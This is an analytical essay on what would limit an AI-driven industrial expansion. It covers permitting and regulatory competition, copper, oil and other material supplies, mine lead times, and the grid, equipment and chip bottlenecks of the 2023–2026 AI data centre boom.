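A developer that built as quickly as Tesla did in Shanghai could finish a plant before the agency corrected an unlawful approval. Neighbors who opposed the plant might then win in court without getting it removed.

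The act could matter more for power than for factories. It expands federal authority over power lines between states, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). The version introduced in September, U.S. Congress' *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), also had a section on connecting new power stations to the grid faster. Electricity is the slowest of the key industries to expand in Binder's model, so faster approvals for power projects could shorten the whole transition. But the act reforms federal approvals, so a city council can still refuse to rezone a field for a factory.

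Agencies have only begun to apply the act, so how much time it will save is unknown. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) reports the Trump administration's prediction of $1.5 trillion in new energy investment, along with a dispute over where the money will go. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the act's main authors, wanted more renewable energy, which Trump has been reluctant to support.

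Other governments have made narrower changes:

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 environmental review reform | Law | Exempts advanced manufacturing on industrial land from state environmental review |
| EU Net-Zero Industry Act | Law since 2024 | Sets limits of 9 to 18 months for permits for factories that make clean-energy equipment |
| EU renewable energy directive | Law since 2023 | Sets a one-year limit for most onshore projects in areas chosen for fast approval |
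| UK AI Growth Zones | Government programme | Offers help with planning and power, mainly for data centres |
| US "Freedom Cities" | Proposal | Would create new cities on federal land, which some supporters want to exempt from certain federal rules |

None of these would let a firm build whatever automated factory it liked. National and local authorities would also need enough staff to meet the European limits.

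### Whether one permissive place is enough

Binder thinks rules against automated factories would fail because some government would always allow the factories, and countries that refused would fall behind. Even if the United States and China both refused, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI.

This kind of competition already affects policy. Trump presented the new permitting act as a way to help the United States compete with China, according to One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026). However, senators had negotiated for years before the act passed, so rivalry does not always bring quick reform.

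The argument works much better for factories than for the networks that serve them. A factory needs only one willing county, while a power line, railway or pipeline needs every county on its route, unless a higher authority can overrule them. For example, if ten counties decide independently and each has a 10% chance of accepting a factory, the chance that at least one accepts is 65%. If a power line has to cross all ten and each has a 90% chance of accepting it, the chance that they all accept is only 35%.

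Binder's argument also works poorly where firms have to be near their customers. If one city banned automated warehouses, firms offering next-day delivery there would not move their warehouses to another continent. Ports and mines are limited to certain places too, although a country that refused a new port might lose trade to a neighbour.

A permissive country could start small and still overtake the rest of the world combined. If it had 1% of the world's industrial capacity and doubled it every year, this would take under seven years if capacity elsewhere didn't grow, and a little over eight if capacity elsewhere doubled every five years. Both figures leave out the slow first doubling, which would be harder for a country with few machine makers of its own.

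But small countries would soon need more energy than they could produce. At 40 watts per square metre, solar panels covering the whole of the United Arab Emirates would supply less than a fifth of the energy the world now uses, while panels on a tenth of Saudi Arabia would supply nearly half. One large, sunny country might therefore be enough for many doublings, but one permissive city or special zone would not.

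Other countries could also refuse to sell a permissive country the advanced chips and capable AI it would need to become a new industrial power. Only a few countries produce these. Binder mentions that the American government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Similar controls could delay the country for years, though not forever if it could develop its own AI. They would work only if all the main producers agreed to them, because the country would need only one willing seller.

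Even if the world's industry grew quickly, a place that refused new plants would change slowly. If its capital stock grew by 2% a year, half of it would still be old after 14 years, when most of the world's capital could be new. Residents might be happy with this if they could buy cheap imports and keep their surroundings as they are, but their government would have less industry to tax or to use in a war.

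### Whether authoritarian states have an advantage

Researchers at Forethought think authoritarian countries might find it easier to expand industry quickly. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) names China and Saudi Arabia as countries that might combine a strong industrial base with permissive rules. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether such states could lose the race to human-level AI and still become the leading industrial powers.

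Tesla's Shanghai factory fits this view, because the city wanted it and could bring land, permits and electricity together. But TSMC reached volume production sooner in Japan than in Arizona, and Japan is a democracy. Support from local and national government may matter more than whether a country holds free elections.

An authoritarian government might also block automation to protect state-owned companies or avoid mass unemployment, and builders would then have nowhere else in the country to go. In a federal democracy, a company that one state refuses can ask dozens of others. Central control is most useful for power lines and railways, where a single local refusal could otherwise stop a project.

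### Buying consent

Builders could also pay people to accept a factory nearby, and high returns would make generous payments much easier to afford. Suppose a $500 million factory earns a 60% return, or $300 million a year. Paying each of the 1,000 nearest households $10,000 a year would cost $10 million, about 3% of those earnings. At a 5% return, the factory would earn $25 million a year, and the same payments would take 40% of it.

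Money would not satisfy everyone. Some residents would refuse any price, and a town might not trust a company to keep paying. The owner of a competing factory might lose as much as the newcomer gained, at least while customers were scarce. Compensation paid after a decision also does not replace a right to take part in it. Indigenous groups opposed the American permitting act because they thought it would weaken the government's duty to consult tribes about projects that affect them, according to a post on More Than Just Parks' page.

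### Whether AI could shorten reviews

AI could write most of an environmental review, check an application for missing information and sort thousands of public comments. Officials could then handle many more cases, but the time each one takes would fall by less, because some fieldwork depends on the season, such as a survey of the birds that nest on a site in spring. If a two-year review included a year of fieldwork and then six months of consultation, instant paperwork would shorten it only to 18 months.

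Reusing reviews would save more time. An agency could study a standard factory design once, or survey a whole region before anyone applied, and then check only what was different about each site.

Opponents would have AI too. Residents who can't afford a lawyer today could use it to find mistakes in a 1,000-page application and write a detailed objection. That might lead to better decisions, but it could also give officials and courts far more to answer. If agencies used AI to write approvals and judge objections, people might reasonably doubt that anyone had considered their concerns.

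### Whether fast growth would bring stricter rules

Permits exist partly to protect people from harm that a factory owner doesn't pay for. An air permit protects people with asthma who live downwind, and a wetland permit may prevent floods in the next town. In a fast-growing economy, these protections would have to become stricter to keep total harm from rising. After five doublings, output would be 32 times as large, so pollution per unit of output would have to fall by 97%.

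Industrial growth has weakened objectors' rights in the past. Under the old doctrine of "ancient lights", a landowner whose windows had long received daylight could stop a neighbour from blocking it. Feldman writes that all but three American states had rejected the doctrine by the late nineteenth century, because judges thought it would hold back development. In 1916, however, New York restricted building with the first citywide zoning code in the United States, partly because new skyscrapers were shading streets and neighbouring buildings.

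In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond argues that anyone who forecasts much faster growth breaking through regulation is implicitly predicting massive violations of property rights and a change of institutional regime. The end of ancient lights suggests that courts can sometimes remove old rights without such an upheaval. But that change took decades, and an economy that doubled every year would put the same pressure on the law within a few years.

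A backlash could come too late to affect the first wave of plants. Under the 2026 act, federal agencies could rarely reopen the permits of completed private projects, so stricter rules would apply mostly to later projects. American air pollution law already sets tougher requirements for new plants than for many old ones. Such rules make new plants more expensive, which can keep old ones running longer, as Salter's comparison of costs would predict.

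In the most polluted areas, the same law can instead encourage owners to close old plants. A large new source of pollution there generally has to offset its emissions with cuts elsewhere, for example by paying an old factory to clean up or shut down. A developer might therefore be unable to build a new plant in such an area until an old one closes.

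## Metals, fuels and other materials

A country that approved every new factory would still need copper for wiring, steel for frames, and fuel or solar panels for power. Materials could limit growth because the ground holds too little of them, because each further tonne takes more effort to extract, or because mines take too long to open. Binder's estimates suggest that metal ores could support several doublings of the economy without slowing it much, but that oil could not. He says less about how soon new mines could start producing.

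### How long reserves would last

Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably today. Resources also include poorer deposits and, in some estimates, undiscovered ones. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which relies largely on US Geological Survey data, copper reserves would last 43 years and iron ore reserves 76 years at today's rate of mining.

These lifetimes mean little in a fast-growing economy. If mining doubled every year, reserves worth R years of today's production would last T years, where

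T = log2(1 + 0.69R)

That gives 4.9 years for copper and 5.7 for iron ore. Counting all the world's iron ore resources, about four times its reserves, would add only two years. It is more useful to ask how large an economy the ore could support, and at what cost.

### Copper, aluminium and iron

Copper is probably the most limiting of the common metals. A mine crushes ore and separates out a concentrate, which a smelter turns into metal. Today's ore is about 0.5% copper, so each tonne of metal takes 200 tonnes of ore. At half that grade it would take 400. Binder therefore assumes that

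mining capital per tonne of copper = today's level × (0.5% / ore grade)

Smelting costs don't rise, because the concentrate is much the same whatever ore it came from.

Binder says that nearly all of the 800 million tonnes of copper ever mined is still in use. If copper in use has to grow in proportion to the economy, each step needs the following:

| Size of economy, relative to today | Further copper needed (million tonnes) | Grade of the poorest ore | Mining capital per tonne, relative to today |
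|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 7,200 | 0.15% | 3.3 |

Reserves of 980 million tonnes would cover the first row. The second row needs more than the 2,100 million tonnes that geologists have identified, and the third needs more than the 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes they think exist, including undiscovered deposits. The last multiplier is therefore very uncertain, and Binder says his method probably fails at that point.

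In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner proposed a threshold in how copper occurs in rock, at a concentration of roughly 0.1%. Above it, copper forms its own mineral grains, which a mill can separate from crushed rock. Below it, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary silicate minerals, and a refiner would have to break down the whole rock chemically, using an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

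Binder's multipliers may be too low even before then, because other things get worse besides ore grade. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that copper mines removed 1.80 tonnes of waste rock for each tonne of ore in 2025, up from 1.47 in 2021. Counting ore and waste together, that is 13% more rock moved per tonne of ore than four years earlier.

Aluminium is the main substitute for copper. It conducts 61% as well for the same cross-section but has a third of the density, so an aluminium cable that carries the same current needs about 1.6 times the cross-section and weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones.

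Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, so its supply depends mainly on electricity for smelting, at about 15 megawatt-hours a tonne. If aluminium replaced all 800 million tonnes of copper in the table's first row, smelting the aluminium would take about 6,000 terawatt-hours, or about 4% of the energy the world uses in a year.

S&P Global is less optimistic about replacing copper with aluminium. It argues that many users have already switched where it was easy, that thick aluminium cables fit badly into crowded server racks, and that building codes often favour copper. Copper miners, who benefit if people think copper is hard to replace, helped sponsor the report. The examples are plausible, but aluminium does not have to work everywhere, because each tonne of copper it replaces in a power line is available for a server rack.

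Iron is much less of a problem. Its ores are 30 to 65% iron, so even the poorest require only about twice as much rock as the best. Binder estimates that mining capital per tonne would rise by at most 40% in an economy ten times the size of today's.

### Why expensive ore hardly slows growth

Binder tested how much a rise in mining costs would lower the maximum growth rate. He started from 79% a year, the earlier figure for plants running day and night.

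| Industry | Growth if its capital needs double | Growth if they rise fivefold | Growth if they rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining | 79% | 78% | 77% |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Oil and gas | 73% | 58% | 41% |
| All mining, including oil and gas | 70% | 50% | 32% |

The growth rate falls roughly in proportion as the total capital required for expansion rises. The results imply that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc account for about 0.25% of that capital, so a tenfold increase in the capital they need adds little more than 2% to the total. Oil and gas account for 8 to 10%, so the same increase there nearly doubles the total.

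For the first several doublings, Binder expects capital needs to rise two- to threefold for copper and similar metals, and about 1.5-fold for iron. Together these increases would reduce growth by about two percentage points.

### Oil and what would replace it

Metal stays in use for decades and recyclers can recover much of it afterwards, but oil is gone once it is burned. People have already used about 1,570 billion barrels, and Binder estimates that producers could recover another 1,500 billion with current technology.

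Binder gives different figures for how far the economy could grow before oil ran out. In the main text of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he says that building an economy four times its present size would largely exhaust the oil, but in the appendix he puts the limit at about twice its present size. The difference seems to depend on which uses of oil one counts. *The AI Industrial Explosion* attributes about 500 billion barrels of past use to building today's capital stock, so the remaining 1,500 billion could build three more stocks of the same size if nobody used oil for anything else. Binder estimates that each new stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels if transport and other uses during the build-out were included. At that rate, the oil would run out when the economy was about two and a half to three times its present size.

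Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large, and coal would last much longer. Some factories already turn gas or coal into liquid fuel. The climate would then be the limit, since burning that much coal would be catastrophic.

An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would have to build its power supply from solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and reactors. These need more capital than today's power stations for the same output. Binder's growth rates for an economy running on a single source give the following doubling times, in years:

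| Source of power | At 2023 costs | At expected 2030 costs | At expected 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Wind | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

With fossil fuels, the economy doubles in 0.9 years at today's extraction costs, or 1.2 years if oil and gas need five times as much capital. Switching to solar with batteries at 2023 costs makes each doubling take roughly twice as long. Binder's August 2026 article likewise concludes that giving up fossil fuels would bring doubling times closer to two years than one.

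Even the bottom row is probably too fast, because four hours of batteries would not keep a steelworks running through the night and the estimates leave out construction time, which would slow nuclear power most. The top row assumes that solar power is available whenever factories need it. Storage therefore matters more than the panels, and cheaper batteries would help more than any new copper deposit.

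### How long a new mine takes

Mines take much longer to open than factories do. Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, studied 232 deposits for the data company S&P Global. The 203 that had become working mines took 14 years on average from discovery to production. The other 29 had completed feasibility studies, which test whether a mine would be practical and profitable, but had not opened. Manalo expects them to take nearly 30 years, largely because of permits.

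Lead times seem to have grown, but some comparisons exaggerate the increase. Manalo says that 30 years is five times the lead time of the 1990s, but the study covers only deposits discovered since 1990, so a mine that opened by 1999 cannot have taken more than ten years. Manalo (2024) included older discoveries and found a smaller rise, from 12.7 years for mines opened in 2005–09 to 17.9 for those opened in 2020–23.

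Cheap machine labour would shorten some stages far more than others. The averages below are S&P figures, as reported by Crux Investor.

| Stage | Average length (years) | What AI and robots could shorten | What could still cause delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies | 12.3 | Drilling, testing samples and designing the mine | Permits, seasonal surveys and local opposition |
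| From feasibility study to construction | 1.7 | Preparing applications | Finance and construction permits |
| Construction to first production | 2.3 | Digging, building and installing machinery | Deliveries and fixing a new plant's faults |

Halving the construction stage would save little more than a year out of 16. Most of the possible saving is in the first stage, but S&P's figures for that stage combine exploration with permits, so they can't be used to estimate how much of that time robots could save.

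If AI and robots cut exploration and studies to three years, the wait before construction to six months and construction to one year, a mine would still take four and a half years to open. An economy that doubled every year would grow to about 23 times its original size in that time.

The first new mines could open sooner, because companies would not have to look for ore first. A project with a finished feasibility study needs only the last two stages, which now take four years. Lead times also include years when nobody wanted to pay for the mine, and investors would be much keener in a boom. The Bystrinskoye copper mine in Russia, for example, opened 32 years after the deposit was discovered, partly because its owners had trouble raising money.

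Politics would still affect how quickly mines open. In the United States, mines take an average of almost 29 years to go from discovery to production, according to S&P Global (2024), which includes projects that have not yet opened. The average is 20 years in Australia and between 10 and 15 in Ghana, Laos and the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to The Deep Dive's account of the same study.

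Arizona's Resolution copper project shows how the delays add up. Prospectors discovered the deposit in about 1995, but some Native American tribes consider the site sacred, and the federal environmental review was completed only in March 2026. The project still needs state permits, and the owners must then build a mine a kilometre deep, so production may not begin until the mid-2030s.

### Whether copper, steel and cement could keep up

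Copper may become scarce even without an industrial explosion. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that existing and planned mines will produce 25% less copper in 2035 than the world will need under current policies. A year earlier, it put the gap at about 30%. S&P Global expects demand to rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, with a shortfall of 10 million. The IEA expects much slower growth, to about 35 million tonnes.

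Such gaps are warnings more than predictions, because prices would rise until people used less copper or companies opened more mines. S&P Global calculated that only about 60% of planned new capacity would be profitable at the average 2025 price of $9,500 a tonne. The price exceeded $14,000 in May 2026, according to the trade-press article *Acid test* (2026).

A fast-growing automated economy would need far more copper than either forecast assumes. Doubling the 800 million tonnes now in use would take 160 million tonnes a year for five years, seven times what mines now produce. New factories would not need that much, because much of today's copper is in houses and consumer goods. But even a quarter of that amount would be 40 million tonnes a year, nearly twice what mines now produce.

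In Binder's model of the transition, mines take as long to build as other capital, at most a year, so the model probably underestimates an early copper shortage. Builders could respond by using aluminium or by outbidding other buyers for copper from existing mines.

Copper could also come from old buildings. Recovering 1% of the copper now in use would supply 8 million tonnes, about a third of a year's mine production. The copper in old buildings would stay there if owners kept them. But high copper prices would give the owner of an empty office tower a reason to strip out the wiring, so a shortage might speed up the retirement of old structures.

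Building more copper smelters would not produce more copper, because existing smelters are already competing for too little concentrate from mines. The IEA reports that smelters outside China used less than 70% of their capacity in 2025, and that the standard annual fee for processing copper concentrate fell to zero in 2026.

Steel production could expand much faster than copper mining because iron ore is plentiful and a steelworks needs little steel compared with what it makes. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that a steelworks takes about 18 days to make as much steel as went into its plant, including the steel its suppliers used. If a steelworks takes a year to build, the earlier lag formula gives a maximum growth rate of about 220% a year for steel alone. Other industries would keep the economy's growth well below that rate.

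Cement is made mostly from limestone and clay, which are common in most countries, so its supply would depend on how quickly companies could build and power kilns. Because cement is heavy and cheap, each region would need its own plants. Companies that wanted to build many factories in a desert might have to build a cement plant there first.

### When one scarce material stops production

As with advanced chips, industry-wide averages can hide a shortage of one cheap material with no substitute. The IEA estimates that tripling the price of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1%. Yet when China restricted exports of seven of them in April 2025, some carmakers had to slow or halt production.

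Sulphuric acid caused a similar problem in 2026. Mines that produce over 15% of the world's newly mined copper use it to dissolve the metal out of the ore. *Acid test* reports that war in the Middle East cut off much of the trade in sulphur, from which factories make the acid, and that China then banned acid exports. Some producers had only 30 to 60 days' supply left. Acid makes up about 13% of costs at an average plant of this kind, but the plant can't produce copper without it.

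Higher prices may not increase the supply of some materials much. The IEA notes that gallium, for example, comes mainly from plants that process aluminium and zinc ores. Few companies would open a zinc mine for the small amount of extra gallium it would provide.

Binder answers that industry would usually find a substitute or pay for a wasteful method. Many electric cars already use batteries without cobalt. To get enough dysprosium, a rare earth that helps magnets withstand heat, miners could process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths and discard what they couldn't sell. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times today's size, each tonne of dysprosium would take about seven times as much mining capital as it does now. That would be expensive for magnet makers but hardly affect the whole economy.

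Some substitutes are much worse than the original. Ferrite magnets store about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets, so a robot with ferrite motors would probably be heavier or weaker. According to the IEA, there are few good alternatives to chromium in stainless steel or germanium in high-performance optical fibre.

Supplying 100 terawatts, about five and a half times the world's present energy use, with Binder's design for very light solar panels would take more caesium and iodine than all known reserves contain. Iodine could come from seawater at a higher cost. Caesium would be harder to find, though Binder thinks engineers could design panels without it.

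Substitution also takes time, because engineers have to redesign and test products before factories can make them. Governments could draw on stockpiles in the meantime. The IEA estimates that storing 11 high-risk materials would cost countries other than the main supplier less than $900 million a year in total. But if use of a material doubled every year, a stockpile equal to a year of today's use would last only about five months in a shortage that began a year from now.

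## What has limited the AI data centre boom

Companies building AI data centres between 2023 and 2026 had plenty of money and wanted new buildings, power supplies and computers as soon as possible. The boom is therefore the nearest thing so far to a test of how fast physical capital can grow when buyers will pay heavily for speed. Old buildings delayed hardly anyone, and some let their new owners start sooner. The longest waits were for grid connections, electrical equipment and chips.

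### The size and speed of the boom

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects capital spending figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which account for most investment in AI infrastructure.

| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Growth on the previous year | Size relative to all US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | – | 3.3% |
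| 2024 | 226 | 51% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 381 | 69% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 98% | 13.7% |

The last column is a rough comparison, because some of the money goes to other countries and some pays for delivery warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Spending rose 1.7-fold in 2025, partly because of higher prices. That is about as fast as Western production of artillery shells has grown during the war in Ukraine.

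Capacity has grown quickly too. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that capacity at data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months, so it doubled in less than a year. The record for the most powerful single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Binder's fully automated economy would double about as fast if its plants ran day and night. But data centres of all kinds used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and one small sector can double much more easily than a whole economy.

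The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to grow more slowly. It rose by 50% in 2025, but the IEA projects that it will triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% a year. The IEA says shortages have made faster growth in the next few years less likely, even though investment is booming. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the IEA's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects that all data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030. That is only slightly more than the 950 the IEA projected in April.

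### Old buildings with useful power connections

The best-known example of a fast build is the first Colossus cluster, which Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, finished in 122 days in a former Electrolux appliance plant in Memphis, Tennessee. The factory provided walls, a roof and a large floor, but far too little electricity. xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers, and its 150-megawatt (MW) grid connection was not ready until May 2025, about eight months after the cluster started running.

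The company then began Colossus 2 in an existing warehouse in the same city. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known AI data centre, with computers that draw 1,246 MW. Most of the other giant sites are newly built, including the second largest, Amazon's 1,037 MW site for Anthropic on former farmland in New Carlisle, Indiana. The exact split between new and reused buildings is uncertain, but developers didn't have to wait for old buildings to wear out before expanding.

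Data centre developers usually want an old site for its power connection. OpenAI and its partners plan a data centre at a Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, which used to be a General Motors car factory. The data centre will probably draw power from the grid because the plant already has a substation, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Bitcoin miners also had large connections, and several now rent their sites to AI companies. Core Scientific, for example, has converted mines for the cloud company CoreWeave. Many bitcoin mines are little more than sheds with fans, so the owner may have to replace almost everything except the connection.

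A recent data centre can be harder to reuse than an old factory. The IEA reports that AI servers packed 11 times as much power into the same space in 2025 as in 2020, and expects another fourfold increase by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then use as much power at its peak as 65 households, weigh more than a pickup truck and give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. A data centre from 2018 may lack the cooling and floor strength for such racks, while a factory that held heavy machines at least has a strong floor.

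Retrofits can still work on a large scale. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Meta fitted 129,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips into data centres it already had. Epoch AI had assumed that the chips were in five buildings it counted as part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, but an industry expert said they went into other buildings. Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's final computing capacity by about a sixth after correcting this mistake and another about a tent that turned out not to be for AI. Satellite photographs and permits leave some doubt about what each building is used for.

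### From ground-breaking to operation

Large AI data centres take between just over a year and 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), which describes Epoch AI's database. A large project can open in stages, as at Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas.

| Date | Stage | Months from ground-breaking |
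|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Work starts on the first two buildings | 0 |
| March 2025 | Work starts on six more | 9 |
| September 2025 | The first two buildings are running | 15 |
| April 2026 | Still only two buildings running, using about 300 MW including cooling | 22 |
| About July 2026 | Epoch AI lists the site's computers at 824 MW | 25 |

In April 2026 Epoch AI moved its estimate for the last two of the site's eight buildings from July to November, after a post by Oracle implied that the site was behind schedule. The two buildings running in April had about 200 MW of computers, so all eight would draw roughly 800 MW. Epoch AI's later figure was 824 MW, so the delay may have been shorter than it estimated in April.

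After the roof is finished, a building still needs work on its interior, racks of computers and network. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days for this before the building starts operating, about a third of the time Abilene's first buildings took. If the cooling or power equipment still hasn't appeared after 150 days, Epoch AI pushes back its estimated start date.

Land has been relatively easy to find. Vantage's Frontier campus in Texas will have ten single-storey buildings and a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts (GW) on about 1,200 acres, according to w.media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas* (2025). The buildings will cover 3.7 million square feet, only 7% of the site. At $10,000 an acre, the land would cost $12 million. An AI data centre this size costs roughly $60 billion including its computers, at about $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, so the land would be about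 0.02% of the total.

Solar panels to power the campus would cover seven times its area. Binder gives 40 watts per square metre for a sunny site, so 1.4 GW would take 35 square kilometres of panels.

### Which shortages caused the longest waits

The World Energy Outlook names slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory as the main limits on growth. The ranking below is a judgement for the United States, based mostly on how long each wait is compared with the time it takes to build a data centre.

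| Rank | Limit | Reported wait or shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grid connection | A new high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long as a data centre |
| 2 | Transformers and gas turbines | Two to four years for transformers, and up to five for the largest |
| 3 | Memory and chip packaging | Memory shortage likely to last until at least the end of 2027 |
| 4 | Permits and local opposition | Varies, but a refusal can end a project |
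| 5 | Skilled labour | Less evidence of long delays |

*Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), an article about the Outlook, is the source of the figures for grid works and transformers. It puts the usual construction time for a data centre at two to three years. A developer who applied for a new line when construction started could therefore finish the building two or three years before the line was ready. Expanding a region's grid can take 10 to 15 years.

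Some of the delay comes from how grid companies use the wires they already have. More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide, including solar farms, batteries and data centres, are stuck in connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The IEA estimates that better equipment on existing lines and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 GW of these projects in the near term.

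Flexible rules help because companies build grids for the few hours a year when demand is highest. A data centre that agreed to use less power in those hours, or to run on its own batteries, could connect without a new line. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. They need some batteries anyway because the power use of AI servers can swing by more than half their capacity within a second.

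The queues also exaggerate how much developers will build. In some of the main markets, demand from planned data centres would exceed the whole local system's current peak demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Developers often apply in several places and build in only one. Grid companies can't easily tell which applications are serious, so speculative ones delay the rest.

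Chips rank third because most of the evidence concerns individual sites, where electricity usually causes the longest delay. Chips may matter more worldwide. A developer who can't get power in Virginia can try Texas, but a memory shortage affects AI data centres everywhere. If chipmakers can supply only enough memory for a million AI chips, connecting more sites to the grid will not produce more working computers.

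The IEA describes a scramble for electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital. It does not mention construction workers, although thousands of electricians and pipefitters work on the largest sites. Using robots only on building sites might therefore save less time than expected, because a site finished six months early would often wait six months longer for its substation.

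### Generating power on site

Many American developers have tried to avoid the grid queue by installing gas turbines beside their data centres. The IEA finds that a reliable supply requires 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because turbines break down and need maintenance.

Building its own gas plant is worth the cost to a developer if it saves enough time. Suppose gas plants cost $2,000 per kilowatt and the developer installs 50% more capacity than it needs. The power supply then costs $3,000 for each kilowatt of data centre, about 7% of the cost of the data centre and its computers. If each kilowatt of data centre would earn $10,000 a year after running costs, opening a year sooner brings in more than three times the cost of the gas plant. Some of that income would have come later anyway, but a developer that waits may lose it to competitors.

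Turbines have become scarce in turn, as orders rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA doubts that on-site generation will always be faster for large projects. About a fifth of the American on-site gas projects it tracked by satellite had started clearing land or building. It thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas might power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. O'Sullivan reports that the world will add 120 GW of data centre capacity by then, so most new sites will still need the grid.

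The turbines in Memphis let xAI avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they added to air pollution for people living nearby. Residents objected that xAI was running them without permits near neighbourhoods that already had dirty air. The company argued that temporary turbines didn't need permits. In July 2025 the county health department approved 15 turbines, and campaigners continued to challenge the project.

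Burning gas and coal for data centres also adds to climate change. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports the Outlook's forecast that data centres' carbon dioxide emissions will rise by 70% by 2030. Amazon, Google and Meta have signed agreements for new nuclear reactors, but O'Sullivan writes that these will not arrive before the 2030s. Old reactors can be restarted sooner, and owners are reopening one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to supply data centres.

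### Why suppliers do not simply expand

Most of the wait for a transformer is time in a queue, and queues grow quickly when factories are already full. If a turbine maker was just keeping up with its orders and orders then rose by 70%, its queue would lengthen by more than eight months every year until it increased production.

Suppliers have reason to hesitate before building new factories, which may take two years to open and 20 years to pay for themselves. AI companies might cut their orders long before then. Gas turbine makers went through a similar drop when American power companies ordered large numbers of turbines around 2000 and then almost stopped.

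Investors in data centres face a similar problem. In its essay on lead times, Epoch AI argued in 2025 that they would expand in steps, checking the returns from each before paying for the next. It also estimated that lead times grow by about a year with every tenfold increase in scale:

| Investment by one AI company | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of chips | About half a year |
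| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

How fast capacity grows depends on the size of each expansion and the time between expansions. If investors multiply capacity by m every L years, its average annual growth rate is m^(1/L) − 1.

| Size of each step | One-year wait | Two-year wait | Five-year wait |
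|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 100% | 41% | 15% |
| Tenfold increase | 900% | 216% | 58% |

Investors' confidence can matter more to growth than construction speed. Investors willing to increase capacity tenfold at a time could expand faster, even if each expansion took five years, than investors who doubled capacity every two years.

Epoch AI expected longer lead times to slow the growth of AI computing, and suggested that a trillion-dollar cluster might come around 2035 instead of 2030. Growth in spending had not slowed by 2026. Sites take one to three years to build and spending nearly doubled in a year, so the largest firms are ordering new capacity before they know how profitable the previous round will be. Wachter and Wachter think these firms risk bankruptcy if profits do not keep up with spending.

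Some sites are also progressing faster than Epoch AI expected. In its 2025 essay, Epoch AI expected Meta to complete its Hyperion cluster in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, it expected Hyperion to have as much computing power as 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. The two dates may refer to different stages of the project, but the newer forecast shows no sign of the long delay that the essay predicted.

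### Local opposition and electricity bills

Opponents have more clearly affected where data centres are built than how many are built. The village of Lordstown, which has an OpenAI site, has banned further data centres, and people in Michigan have opposed another OpenAI site. Epoch AI nevertheless found that building had started at all seven of OpenAI's American sites, early enough to finish by 2029.

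Developers who are refused in one place can often build in another. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large data centre called Project Blue, and the developer continued with a revised plan outside the city limits. This supports Binder's view that one willing place may be enough, at least for a building that can stand almost anywhere. That view would be less true if many places refused at once, or if opponents also blocked the power lines.

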